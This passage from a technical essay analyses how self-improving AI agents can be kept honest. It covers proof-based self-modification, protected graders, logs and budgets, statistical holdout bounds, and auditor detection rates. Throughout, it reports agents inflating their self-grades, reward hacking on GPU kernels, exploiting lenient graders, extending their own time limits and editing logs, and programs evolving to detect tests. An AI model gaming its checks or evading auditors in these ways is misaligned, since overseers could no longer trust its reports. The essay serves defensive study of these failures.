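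Some of the proofs a Gödel machine needs may be easy. To prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the installation time, the machine only has to show that making the change has higher expected utility than not making it, without calculating either value. But it has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove. This is why the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced proof with benchmark scores, and *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with statistical evidence.

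A proof is also only as reliable as its axioms. Thompson's evolved circuit relied on cells with no connected path to its output, so a valid proof based only on the logic diagram could have been wrong about how the chip worked. If the reward is a flawed proxy, a correct proof can even lead a machine to game it. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If the machine can prove that some action will make the outside world set those bits to 1, it can prove that a rewrite that does nothing but take that action is an improvement.

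### Trusting a successor's proofs

A proof requirement can also reject safe changes. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. The most straightforward version runs into a logical difficulty known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that also acts only on proofs in $T$. The agent can't check every future action in advance, particularly if the successor is meant to be cleverer. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Writing $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", it needs to prove

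$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every relevant statement $\varphi$. This looks harmless, since the agent already relies on $T$. But Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ only if it can also prove $\varphi$ itself.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent, in $T$, to $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$. Such a sentence exists in any system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic.

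1. If $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$. It can confirm that it has proved $\psi$, so it proves $\varphi$ as well. $T$ can carry out this reasoning about itself, which gives $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
2. If $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, the two combine to give $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
3. That is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ has now proved $\psi$ and can prove $\Box\psi$.
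4. Steps 2 and 3 together give $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is "this action is safe", an agent that could prove the guarantee for every action could prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", only an inconsistent system can prove the guarantee.

The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ extend $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in $T_{10}$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_9$. But each successor uses a weaker system than the one before it, and the tenth, which reasons in $T_0$, cannot approve another.

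An agent could build a successor that only finds proofs, then check those proofs and act on them itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that, for a machine changing its own code, this could mean restricting which parts it may rewrite. Checking a finished proof is much easier than trusting every proof the successor might find, but the original checker stays in control and cannot be upgraded.

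Another approach weakens the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences like $\psi$. It proposes two replacements that avoid the obstacle.

Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results for agents that maximise expected utility. One such agent, which chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on its outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything in a single calculation never has to trust a later version of itself.

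An agent that makes its decisions one at a time may fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It earns \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a probability $p$ that it pressed red the first time, red is worth $5p$ dollars and green $10(1-p)$, so it presses red whenever $p$ is above two thirds. It would then do better to modify itself to always press green. Demski and colleagues can rule out such changes by assuming that the agent never faces this kind of problem, but they call that assumption unjustifiable.

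### What Rice's theorem rules out

Automatic tests for good modifications face a different limit. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Performs better than the current version" compares two programs, so it is not quite this kind of property. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) therefore gives a separate argument that no universal test of improvement exists.

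Suppose a test always correctly predicts whether a modification will perform well. A programmer can then write a modification that first runs the test on its own code. The modification performs badly if the test approves it and well if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way.

This rules out a single test that is correct for every possible modification, but not a proof about a particular modification. A test may also return "don't know", and a cautious system can reject every modification that gets that result. Similarly, the Gödel machine makes only changes it can prove useful.

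Restricting the designs can make complete checking possible. A controller with no memory that receives 20 binary inputs faces only 1,048,576 combinations, so a computer can test them all if every run has a time limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* lists bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals as ways around its result. Schmidhuber points out that Rice's theorem concerns infinite sets of inputs, while a real machine handles a limited number of events in its lifetime. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such results limit repeated self-improvement but do not make it impossible.

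Engineers can also require properties that are easier to check. It is usually easy to determine whether a robot's body is under 3.5 metres tall, or whether an edit changes a particular file, while it is very hard to prove that an edit will improve an agent in every future task. The height limit kept the falling pole's score far below a normal walker's without a general proof about behaviour, but somebody first had to realise that height mattered.

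### Do the theorems apply to trained models?

One objection is that trained models may not maximise a utility function. Training adjusts a network's weights until the network tends to produce outputs that score well. The result might be a collection of habits, without a stable goal to protect or a tendency to compare its possible successors.

Everitt and colleagues (2016) describe perfect rationality as a limit that increasingly intelligent systems might approach. That is a reason to study ideal agents, but the paper's safety theorem may not hold for systems that are only close to the limit. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it fails for agents with bounded rationality. Small mistakes can add up over many changes. If an agent unknowingly loses 1 percent of its remaining performance with each rewrite, it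 has about 37 percent left after 100 rewrites.

The predicted incentive to tamper depends less on the model being a maximiser, because the training process can maximise reward even if the model doesn't. Africa and Ting quantify this incentive, using an experiment in which models controlled their own reward by grading themselves. If honest work earns at most $r$ per step in expectation and a perfect grade earns 1, an agent gives up at least $1 - r$ in expected reward for each honest step, or at least 0.8 when $r$ is 0.2.

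Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise news articles in one sentence. The two self-grading conditions used identical prompts and differed only in whether the model's grade set its reward, so comparing them shows the effect of controlling the reward.

After each round, training made an output more likely if its reward was above the recent average and less likely if it was below. A model that happened to give itself a high grade therefore became more likely to do so again, even if it did not understand the reward or plan to exploit it.

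The models inflated their grades much less for film reviews than for summaries. For reviews, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.20 when the grade was the reward, and were about equal to accuracy or below it when it was not. The results for summaries may exaggerate the models' overconfidence, because the outside measure counted words shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. That problem affects both self-grading conditions, so it does not explain the difference between them.

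Llama mostly stopped attempting the task when its reward was the grade it gave itself, but Mistral still got about 75 percent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting warn that disconnecting the grade from the reward may not be enough to stop inflation in more capable models. A model that had information that people used its self-evaluations to decide whether to deploy it could still have an incentive to inflate them. Their experiment was not designed to detect this.

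## Which parts should stay outside the agent's reach?

Neither rational choice nor a proof requirement stops an agent from gaming a flawed proxy, so people who build self-improvement loops usually rely on keeping certain files where the agent cannot edit them. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that works this way. The agent may rewrite its "genome", which includes its prompts, tools and memory. Anything that would let it change its own grade belongs to a "kernel", and the system rejects any rewrite that changes even one byte of a kernel file.

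The main candidates to keep outside the agent's reach are the grader, the test data, the raw logs, the rule that selects versions, the compute budget and the record of which version came from which. The drawback is that an agent sometimes has a legitimate reason to change one of them.

### AIDE², a loop with a hidden grade

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI in which one AI agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another. The agent being rewritten works on AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target or finding a better algorithm for a hard combinatorial problem. It sees a public score for each solution it tries. When it has spent a fixed sum of money on a task, it submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over all the tasks. The system keeps a rewrite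 only if the rewritten agent's grade beats the best so far. Neither agent can change that rule or the budgets.

In an eight-day run, the loop accepted 7 of 99 proposed rewrites, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any task used for selection. These benchmarks are better evidence of real improvement than the grade, because the rewriting agent could see the private grades of earlier versions. Over 99 attempts, it could have fitted its changes to the private data without reading it.

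The private grade affected which versions survived. Across this run and two others, about a quarter of the scored rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best version on the public score. A loop that selected on public scores would have accepted rewrites like these. Some were probably lucky on the public data, so the figure doesn't measure how often gaming occurred.

The Weco researchers then tested for gaming on a type of task the loop had never used. Each agent sped up GPU kernels from KernelBench, and the researchers inserted the resulting kernels into full training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2 percent faster alone but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there. Across 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the reward hacking rate fell from 55 percent for the first agent to 32 percent for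 the last. The production agent's rate was 39 percent.

These percentages correspond to 21 cases and 12 cases. If the cases were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{38} + \frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{38}} \approx 0.11,$$

so the drop of 23 points is about two standard errors. That is suggestive but not strong. The cases also aren't fully independent, since both agents worked on the same 38 combinations and some of these may share a kernel. The final agent's lead over the production agent is only three cases.

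The cause of the drop is also unclear, because the researchers did not run the loop without the separation between public and private scores and cannot say which rewrite was responsible. One plausible cause is a fixed reminder in every coding prompt that hidden data would decide the score and that robust solutions were preferred. An engineer could write that reminder by hand in a minute. The researchers also work for the company that develops the agent, so an independent replication would be valuable.

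### The grader

The strongest case is for protecting the grader. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, scoring with an untouched copy of the grader prevented all successful tampering, and keeping such a copy takes almost no extra resources.

However, an agent can't fix faults in a locked grader. One of AIDE²'s private scoring scripts failed on all of its test cases whenever a single case failed. The final agent contained a small patch that stopped one failure from causing the others. This was a legitimate fix, and a fully locked grader would have prevented it.

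The repair also shows that AIDE²'s boundary had a gap, because a change to the agent's code altered how a private test ran. A patch that hid real failures might have passed through the same gap. Some of the rise in the grade may also have come from the repair rather than from better research by the agent. If a solution passed nine of ten cases, the broken script would give it 0 and the repaired one 0.9.

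Agents can instead report faults and leave the repair to a person. Ganesan's agents did this several times. In a task about arranging quantum circuits, two of them found that their checking program crashed because someone had left placeholders unfilled. They worked around the problem and mentioned it in their reports. This keeps honest repairs possible, but the loop has to wait for someone to read the reports.

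Locking the grader also doesn't fix a badly chosen score. Ganesan's agents exploited lenient scoring rules four times without editing any of them. One task was to build the smallest transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent reduced the parameter count to one in two and a half minutes by turning four of the network's weights into constants in the program. Ganesan then counted those constants as weights and got a true total of five.

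In another run, an agent wrote the grader and got the direction of the score backwards, a mistake that locking the grader would have preserved. The system tested the grader on known cases, had a second agent try to break it, and later had a third agent check the final result without seeing the grader. All three checks missed the error because they tested whether the grader accepted valid solutions, not whether better solutions scored higher.

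### Test data, and organisms that recognised the test

If an agent can write to the test data, it can destroy the evidence against it, as the evolved program did when it deleted its target files. Read access alone can be enough to cheat. Shah and Kathrotia describe coding agents that searched a project's version history for the fix a human had already made. Removing the history and the network connection prevents this. But programmers also read a project's history for legitimate reasons, so an agent tested without it gets no credit for learning to use it well.

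An agent that can't edit or copy the test data may still be able to recognise it. Lehman and colleagues report a case from Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and compete for space. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and therefore replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to remove every mutation that sped up replication. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

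Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so the test never measured their real speed.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random, from the same distribution that the organisms met in their normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. As a simplified model, suppose an organism performs them with probability $p$ on each occasion, and the system deletes it if it performs them in any of $k$ tests. The chance that it passes every test and then replicates fast on a given later occasion is

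$$p(1-p)^k.$$

With one test, this chance is highest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 25 percent. With ten tests, it is highest at $p = 1/11$, where it is about 3.5 percent. More tests make the strategy less likely to succeed, but the chance never reaches zero.

Randomisation can be enough when the flaw is a simple pattern. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, neural networks had to learn which objects were edible. The researchers had always alternated food with poison, so the networks learned to alternate between eating and not eating without looking at the objects. Shuffling the order fixed this. Shuffling could not fix the problem in Ofria's experiment, because fast replication led to deletion in the test and to more offspring everywhere else.

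### The record of lineage

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage. In real time, the system deleted any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. The comparison used the organisms' behavior in their normal environment, so behaving differently in the test no longer helped them.

A self-improvement loop cannot copy this rule directly, because Ofria wanted no improvement and the rule forbade any descendant from doing better than its ancestors. The loop can instead keep a lineage record to show whether test scores and performance in real use rise together over many versions. The record also lets a reviewer compare a version's code with its parent's, which is how the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers noticed that the hallucination markers had disappeared.

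If an agent could edit the record of its versions, it could hide the version in which a bad change first appeared. A record can also contain too little detail to be useful. Wang, Zhang and Shao could not trace how long suspected tampering lasted in ADAS, because the released files did not show which version descended from which.

Protecting the record mostly requires storage, and it rules out few legitimate improvements, since an agent can add a correction without erasing the original entry. However, Shah and Kathrotia warn that when engineers tighten their safety rules, the scores of archived versions go out of date, and unsafe versions may survive unless someone tests them again.

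### Raw logs

A loop that improves an agent needs access to the agent's logs. Shah and Kathrotia describe experiments in which an optimiser that received only scores or short summaries made little progress, while one that could search complete records of earlier runs found faults that recurred across dozens of them. Hiding the logs would therefore prevent a lot of genuine improvement.

Audits that Shah and Kathrotia cite found that commercial coding agents could alter or delete their own local logs, which would remove evidence of rule-breaking. One compromise is to make the logs readable but not writable, but an agent's log often doubles as its working memory, and better memory management is one of the most useful things a scaffold can learn. AIDE²'s final agent, for example, gave its model a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of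 the outside benchmarks.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system for running agents that extend themselves. The system keeps its log separate from what the model sees. Only the surrounding software can write to the log, and it can only add entries. The model sees a view computed from the log. This view can leave out or condense old messages without changing the original entries.

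### The selection rule

A version of an agent that controls selection could favour itself and its descendants, whatever its score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept both selection and evaluation fixed in their main experiments with Hyperagents. They write that this makes the system safer and more stable but limits how fully it can modify itself. So far there is little sign that this limit hurts performance much, since the parent-selection rules that agents wrote did no better than the researchers' own.

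AIDE² avoids part of the trade-off because it selects at two levels. Its research agent chooses which of its own draft solutions to develop, and the loop could rewrite how the agent makes that choice. The first agent always built on its highest-scoring draft. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies and regularly tried a different strategy on its best solution. Only the rule that decides which agent survives was fixed, so the agent could become better at searching without gaining any control over its own survival.

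Ganesan set a less helpful boundary for the Infinity Machine. Its kernel included a list of named strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", which the agent could not change. The system drew one strategy from the list for each attempt, and only one strategy produced a gain in the first 16 attempts. Ganesan rewrote the list by hand for mathematical problems, and the next mathematics session produced a new result in quantum information. Ganesan now wants the agent to propose strategies, subject to the same tests as its other edits.

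### The compute budget

An agent that can raise its own budget may raise its score without using its resources any better. The AI Scientist did something similar when it extended its time limit. Engineers must also choose the right quantity to limit. Lehman and colleagues report that when a test capped the processor time a program could use, evolution produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none. In L3M, an agent that starts helper agents has to lend them part of its own budget, so it cannot gain resources by creating more agents.

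Shah and Kathrotia measured the effect of a token cap using 40 held-out bug-fixing tasks. An unrestricted rewrite of the scaffold raised the agent's turn limit from 12 to 28, and the agent solved 17 tasks with about 452,000 tokens each. A scaffold from a search that had to stay under a token cap solved 16 tasks with about 47,000 tokens each, so nearly all of the extra tokens were unnecessary.

A fixed budget will sometimes block a change that is worth the extra cost. The Infinity Machine once wrote itself four pieces of advice, which raised its score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 but made it cost 2.02 times as much to run. The kernel rejected the change because its limit was 1.5 times the previous cost. Little was lost, since the gain was within noise, but the kernel would also have rejected a large gain at that cost. An agent can still benefit from seeing its budget. Hyperagents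 wrote code that encouraged ambitious changes when many rounds remained and cautious ones near the end.

The code that launches each version and enforces these limits also needs protection, but it is easy to overlook because it neither grades nor records anything. Wang, Zhang and Shao list running a version among the functions agents can tamper with. It accounted for 42 percent of their findings in ADAS, although their auditor often mislabelled the function involved.

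### Limits on the design itself

Engineers can also restrict the bodies and tools available to the agent. For example, Ha capped changes to a robot's dimensions at 75 percent, and engineers removed certain coils from the tokamak controller's options.

Size limits work well when an expert can name a size that no acceptable design would exceed. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary search for optical lenses that did twice as well as designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had thought to set a limit on thickness, which would have excluded this lens without ruling out any that would fit a usable camera.

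Restricting the building blocks is harder to evaluate. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the restricted search could edit only one of the scaffold's four modules at a time, and each edit had to pass a separate validation test. When they moved the finished scaffolds to a stronger model, the scaffold from the restricted search solved 15 of 40 tasks and the one from the unrestricted search solved 12. With the original model, however, the unrestricted scaffold solved 10 of 20 tasks from a software project that neither search had used, and the restricted scaffold solved 8. The experiment does not show whether editing one module at a time helped, because these differences are small and the restricted search also had other rules and used about four times as many trial runs.

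Eisenach and colleagues limit what a new tool can do rather than restricting agents to a list of approved tools, which would stop them from writing their own. An L3M agent may write any program, but the program must declare which permissions it needs, such as access to a folder or the network, and it can use only those the agent already has. The system checks this automatically before it accepts the tool. This prevents a tool from extending the agent's reach, but the agent can still use a tool to game a score with the permissions it has. For example, an agent that may write an answer file can write a tool that fills the file with memorised answers.

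### The case for an open design

People who favour open-ended search object to limits on designs because the search is meant to find unusual ones. A limit reflects what its designer already knows, so it may exclude the discoveries that would justify the search. Sakana AI points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had low-scoring ancestors, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in Hyperagents. These findings are a good reason to keep weak versions in the archive, but they are weaker evidence about how wide the range of permitted designs should be. The ARC-AGI-3 experiment is better evidence on that point, because agents scored far higher when they could edit more of their scaffold.

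One reply is that developers can keep the grader constant and still let the agent change the design, so they don't have to choose between safety and discovery. AIDE² largely does this. Its rewriting agent could change the research agent's search method, memory and prompts, while the survival rule and the budgets stayed the same. The reply is convincing about tampering as long as the design cannot affect how the test runs. That condition failed for Cheney's soft robots, whose small bodies made the simulator less accurate, and in AIDE², where a patch changed the scoring script.

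Putting the grader outside the agent's reach helps much less when the score itself is wrong. A grader that nobody can edit will still reward a 20-metre lens or a falling pole, and a freer design gives the search more ways to reach such results. People then have to repair the score or limit the design. Where experts can name a firm limit, such as a maximum thickness or a spending cap, they should probably impose it, because it excludes little that anyone wants. Elsewhere, repairing the score keeps more useful designs available, but it can take many attempts. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with the physicists' energy model as the grader. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, and the search found low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical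 law. At that point they ended the collaboration.

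## How much more checking does added design freedom require?

When an agent has more freedom over its design, a high score can mislead in more ways. The winning design may have been lucky on the test tasks, the test may consistently reward the wrong thing, or the agent may have tampered with how the loop produces or records results. A larger test protects only against luck. Finding a systematic flaw requires a different kind of test, and finding tampering requires reading the code.

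### Chance error

Suppose each task gives a score between 0 and 1, and a design's measured score $\hat s$ is its average over $n$ held-out tasks drawn at random. Its true score $s$ is the average it would reach over all such tasks. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the two differ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat s - s| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

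With $N$ designs, the chance that at least one score is this far off is at most $N$ times as large. Setting that total equal to an acceptable risk $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The table shows the result for an error of 5 percentage points and a risk of 5 percent.

| Designs to cover | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 740 |
| 100 | 1,660 |
| 1 million | 3,500 |
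| Every design expressible in 1,000 free bits | 139,000 |

If the errors of all $N$ designs are within the 5-point limit, so is the winning design's error, and the optimizer's curse can't exceed that limit. The number of tasks needed grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of $N$. Multiplying the number of designs by ten adds only about 460 tasks, whereas halving the permitted error quadruples the number needed.

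But each free bit doubles the number of possible designs and adds about 139 to the number of tasks needed. A thousand bits is only about 125 characters of code, and a 10-kilobyte scaffold would need about 11 million tasks.

A loop that tries 100 designs needs only 1,660 tasks if someone fixed those designs before seeing any held-out scores. But in an *adaptive* search, earlier scores influence what the agent builds next, so a different sample of tasks could have led it to different designs. The guarantee therefore has to cover every design the search might have reached. One safe way to do this is to count every design the agent could write.

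*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an argument that often leads to a smaller count. If everything the search has learned from the held-out data fits into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories. Once the search's random choices are fixed, each history leads to one next design.

A loop that reports a three-decimal score for each of 100 designs reveals about 1,000 bits, so it again needs roughly 139,000 tasks. If it reports only whether it accepted each design, it reveals 100 bits and needs about 14,600 tasks. If it also stops after the seventh acceptance, most of the possible histories are ruled out and about 5,500 tasks are enough.

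These are worst-case guarantees, and ordinary loops can do much better. When Hu and Tang's loops selected on 256 items, their final scores were only 1 to 5 points too high.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, a program that lets a search test designs on the same held-out data many times. The search has full access to a separate training set. When it submits a design, Thresholdout compares the design's average scores on the training set and the held-out set. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, so the only new information is that they are close. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with some noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

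The size of the held-out set then depends mainly on how often the search overfits, and only weakly on how many designs it tries. For $m$ designs and a budget of $B$ mismatches, the number of tasks grows roughly as

$$\frac{\sqrt{B}\,\ln m}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and slower-growing terms.

Those constants are large, so the proven saving appears only in long searches. With the same error and risk as before, and a budget of one mismatch, the theorem's explicit formula gives 5.5 million tasks for 100 designs, far more than the simple bound. For a million designs it gives 11 million tasks, while revealing a three-decimal score for each design would require about 1.4 billion. In practice, the method may need far fewer tasks than the proof requires.

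The limit on mismatches is essential. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about $n^2$ adaptive questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution. An agent that deliberately probed the held-out set would soon reach Thresholdout's limit on mismatches.

### Systematic flaws need a different test

One can write a design's measured score as

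$$\hat s(d) = V(d) + b(d) + \text{noise},$$

where $V$ is how well the design serves the intended objective, on the same scale, and $b$ is the error built into the test. More tasks shrink the noise but leave $b$ unchanged. For example, 139,000 trials of a falling 40-metre pole would confirm very precisely that its centre of mass averages 2 metres per second.

A test that measured how far the pole's foot moved would expose the exploit, just as full training runs exposed GPU kernels that were fast only when run alone. *Bad Genius* (2026) applies the idea to scaffolds by building altered versions of a benchmark to catch shortcuts specific to the original. Its search adds each new version it confirms as useful to an archive. If a round confirms none, that is a reason to stop and keep the current scaffold.

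Suppose a test misses 20 percent of exploits. Running it ten times still misses the same 20 percent. Three different tests with independent blind spots would together miss only 0.8 percent, but that figure is too low if the search selects on all three, because selection favours designs that exploit the blind spots the tests share. One kind of test can be kept out of the search so that designs aren't selected for passing it, provided that nobody feeds its results back to the agent.

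### How many things need a test?

In the model that Wang and Huang use to argue that checking cannot keep pace with tools, every aspect of quality costs at least a fixed amount $c$ to check. If $C(T)$ is the total evaluation budget for $T$ tools and $\alpha$ is again the share of pairs that interact, the share of aspects that the evaluation covers is at most

$$\frac{2\,C(T)}{\alpha\, c\, T(T-1)}.$$

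With a budget that grows in proportion to $T$, doubling a large toolset halves this limit.

The argument holds only if $\alpha$ is constant and testing effort rises with the number of pairs. But a single task that uses ten tools exercises 45 pairs, so a tester can cover many interactions without a separate test for each. However, a failure in such a task may not show which pair caused it, and a correct final answer can hide a mistake along the way.

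Wang and Huang consider the proposal to score the whole task at once, and reply that a single score covers only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the evaluator is. This claim is too strong, because if one score matched the intended objective exactly, an agent that maximised it would divide its effort just as the designers wanted. The score needs to fall when any important aspect of the work gets worse. A whole-task score can fail to do this, but we can't conclude from the number of tools alone that it will.

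The model also has a fixed evaluator. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would start making their work harder to evaluate, but this extension doesn't cover agents that edit the evaluator's code.

### How much tampering an auditor would miss

A protected grader removes many opportunities for tampering, but somebody still has to inspect the code that the agent can edit. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Shao, the auditor Luna found 74.9 percent of the planted tampering and the auditor Sol found 86.7 percent.

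If an auditor catches each tampered edit independently with probability $r$, it catches all $k$ of them with probability $r^k$. With five tampered edits, this gives

$$0.749^5 \approx 0.24, \qquad 0.867^5 \approx 0.49.$$

Luna would find all five edits 24 percent of the time, and Sol 49 percent. To find all five 95 percent of the time, an auditor would have to catch each edit about 99 percent of the time. To find all fifty edits equally often, it would have to catch each one 99.9 percent of the time.

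These odds matter if the loop removes only the lines that the auditor flags. If it instead rejects a whole change whenever the auditor flags anything in it, the auditor needs to catch only one of the five edits, so Luna would let the change through about one time in a thousand. But if the agent spread the five edits over five separate changes, each would have a one-in-four chance of getting past Luna.

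Rejecting whole changes also makes false alarms expensive. A single wrongly flagged edit blocks every useful edit in the same change.

Sol cost about 30 times as much as Luna in this test. The 1,801 samples cost \$244.00 with Sol, or about 14 cents each, and \$7.90 with Luna, or less than half a cent each. At those prices, auditing a hundred changes with Sol would cost about \$14, and investigating its false alarms would probably cost much more.

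If the two auditors' mistakes were unrelated, using both would catch 96.7 percent of tampered edits, and would catch all five tampered edits 84 percent of the time. However, Luna and Sol belong to the same family of models, so both may well miss the same edits. Running one of them twice would probably help even less.

### When the set of possible designs grows

A developer can plan checks for a known range of designs, but an agent that builds new tools may extend that range while it runs. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, distinguish agents that can reach only a fixed set of changes from agents whose reachable set keeps growing. Let $V_0$ be the quality of an agent's work at the start, $\eta_t$ its expected gain in round $t$, and $B$ the highest quality it can reach. The gains cannot add up to more than the room left:

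$$\sum_t \eta_t \le B - V_0.$$

If quality starts at 0.6 and the ceiling is fixed at 0.9, at most 30 rounds can each add 0.01 or more, so the gains must shrink towards zero. If the agent keeps extending what it can reach, the ceiling may rise and the gains can continue for longer.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a scaffold can let an agent do more without changing the model. In their example, an unreliable test is holding up a coding agent, so the agent writes a script that isolates the problem. It can then use the script in every later round to check patches it could not have verified before.

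Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis and do not test it. They assume that rewriting a scaffold can enlarge the reachable set and that a frozen model ultimately limits what any scaffold can achieve, but they have measured neither. The mathematics also separates the two kinds of agent less sharply than it seems to, because a benchmark score cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains must eventually shrink even if the set of designs keeps growing.

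A slowdown doesn't show that the set is fixed, either. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming, each commit (a saved batch of changes) tended to change less code than the one before. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools show the same pattern.

The proposed experiment would keep the model fixed and extend its scaffold one step at a time. The agent would start with no tools, then gain the ability to run tests, then to search code, and finally to write and keep its own tools. At each step, researchers would measure how many tasks it could solve given many attempts. If they also counted how often it gamed the tests, the experiment would help show whether design freedom causes gaming.

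According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, AI companies mostly reassess their models after training events. Google DeepMind does so after a post-training run, for example, and Anthropic after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. A scaffold that rewrote itself between assessments could therefore go unnoticed. OpenAI's framework also covers agentic systems that substantially advance the capability frontier.

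The theory is firmer for chance error. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study learners that can change what kinds of predictor they use. They prove that a large enough sample can guarantee that a learner will come close to the best predictor it can reach, whatever the data distribution, if and only if the full set of reachable predictors has limited capacity. Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the predictors can label in every possible way. If self-modification can raise capacity without limit, no sample size gives the guarantee, although the learner may still do well on particular problems.

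Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose accepting a change only if it passes two gates. The new version must beat the old one on validation data by a set margin, and it must belong to a family of predictors with limited capacity. Developers can use the same validation data to test any number of changes if they choose the family and thresholds before seeing the data and the agent cannot edit the gates. Each accepted change then very probably reduces the true error by at least some amount $\tau$. For example, if the error starts at 40 percent and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the loop can accept at most 20 changes.

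### Three rules for when to check

Developers could check every change, check when the agent becomes able to affect new kinds of things, or widen its design freedom in stages. No published experiment seems to compare these rules on the same agent, so the comparison relies largely on reasoning.

| Rule | What drives the cost | What it can miss | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every change | Number of changes | Failures that need several changes together | Experiments on combined changes; theory for chance error |
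| Check when a new kind of reach is added | Number of new permissions, tools or data sources | Exploits that use existing reach | Reasoning only |
| Widen freedom in stages | Number of stages | Exploits that pay off only at a later stage | Theory for chance error; otherwise reasoning |

An automatic model auditor could read every change, while people reserve slower tests for new permissions and the start of each stage. This combination seems a sensible default because the auditor costs so little per change, but nobody has tested it.

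*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a system that checks every change to an agent's scaffold. Its model proposes small edits aimed at particular failures, and the loop keeps an edit only if it improves performance without causing unacceptable losses on held-out tasks.

Over many changes, even a small risk of error per test adds up. Wu and colleagues keep the total risk below $\delta$ by giving the $k$-th test an allowance of

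$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

These allowances never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the loop runs. If a change really improves the average score by $\mu$, the test will accept it with probability at least $1-\beta$ when the number of fresh tasks exceeds

$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

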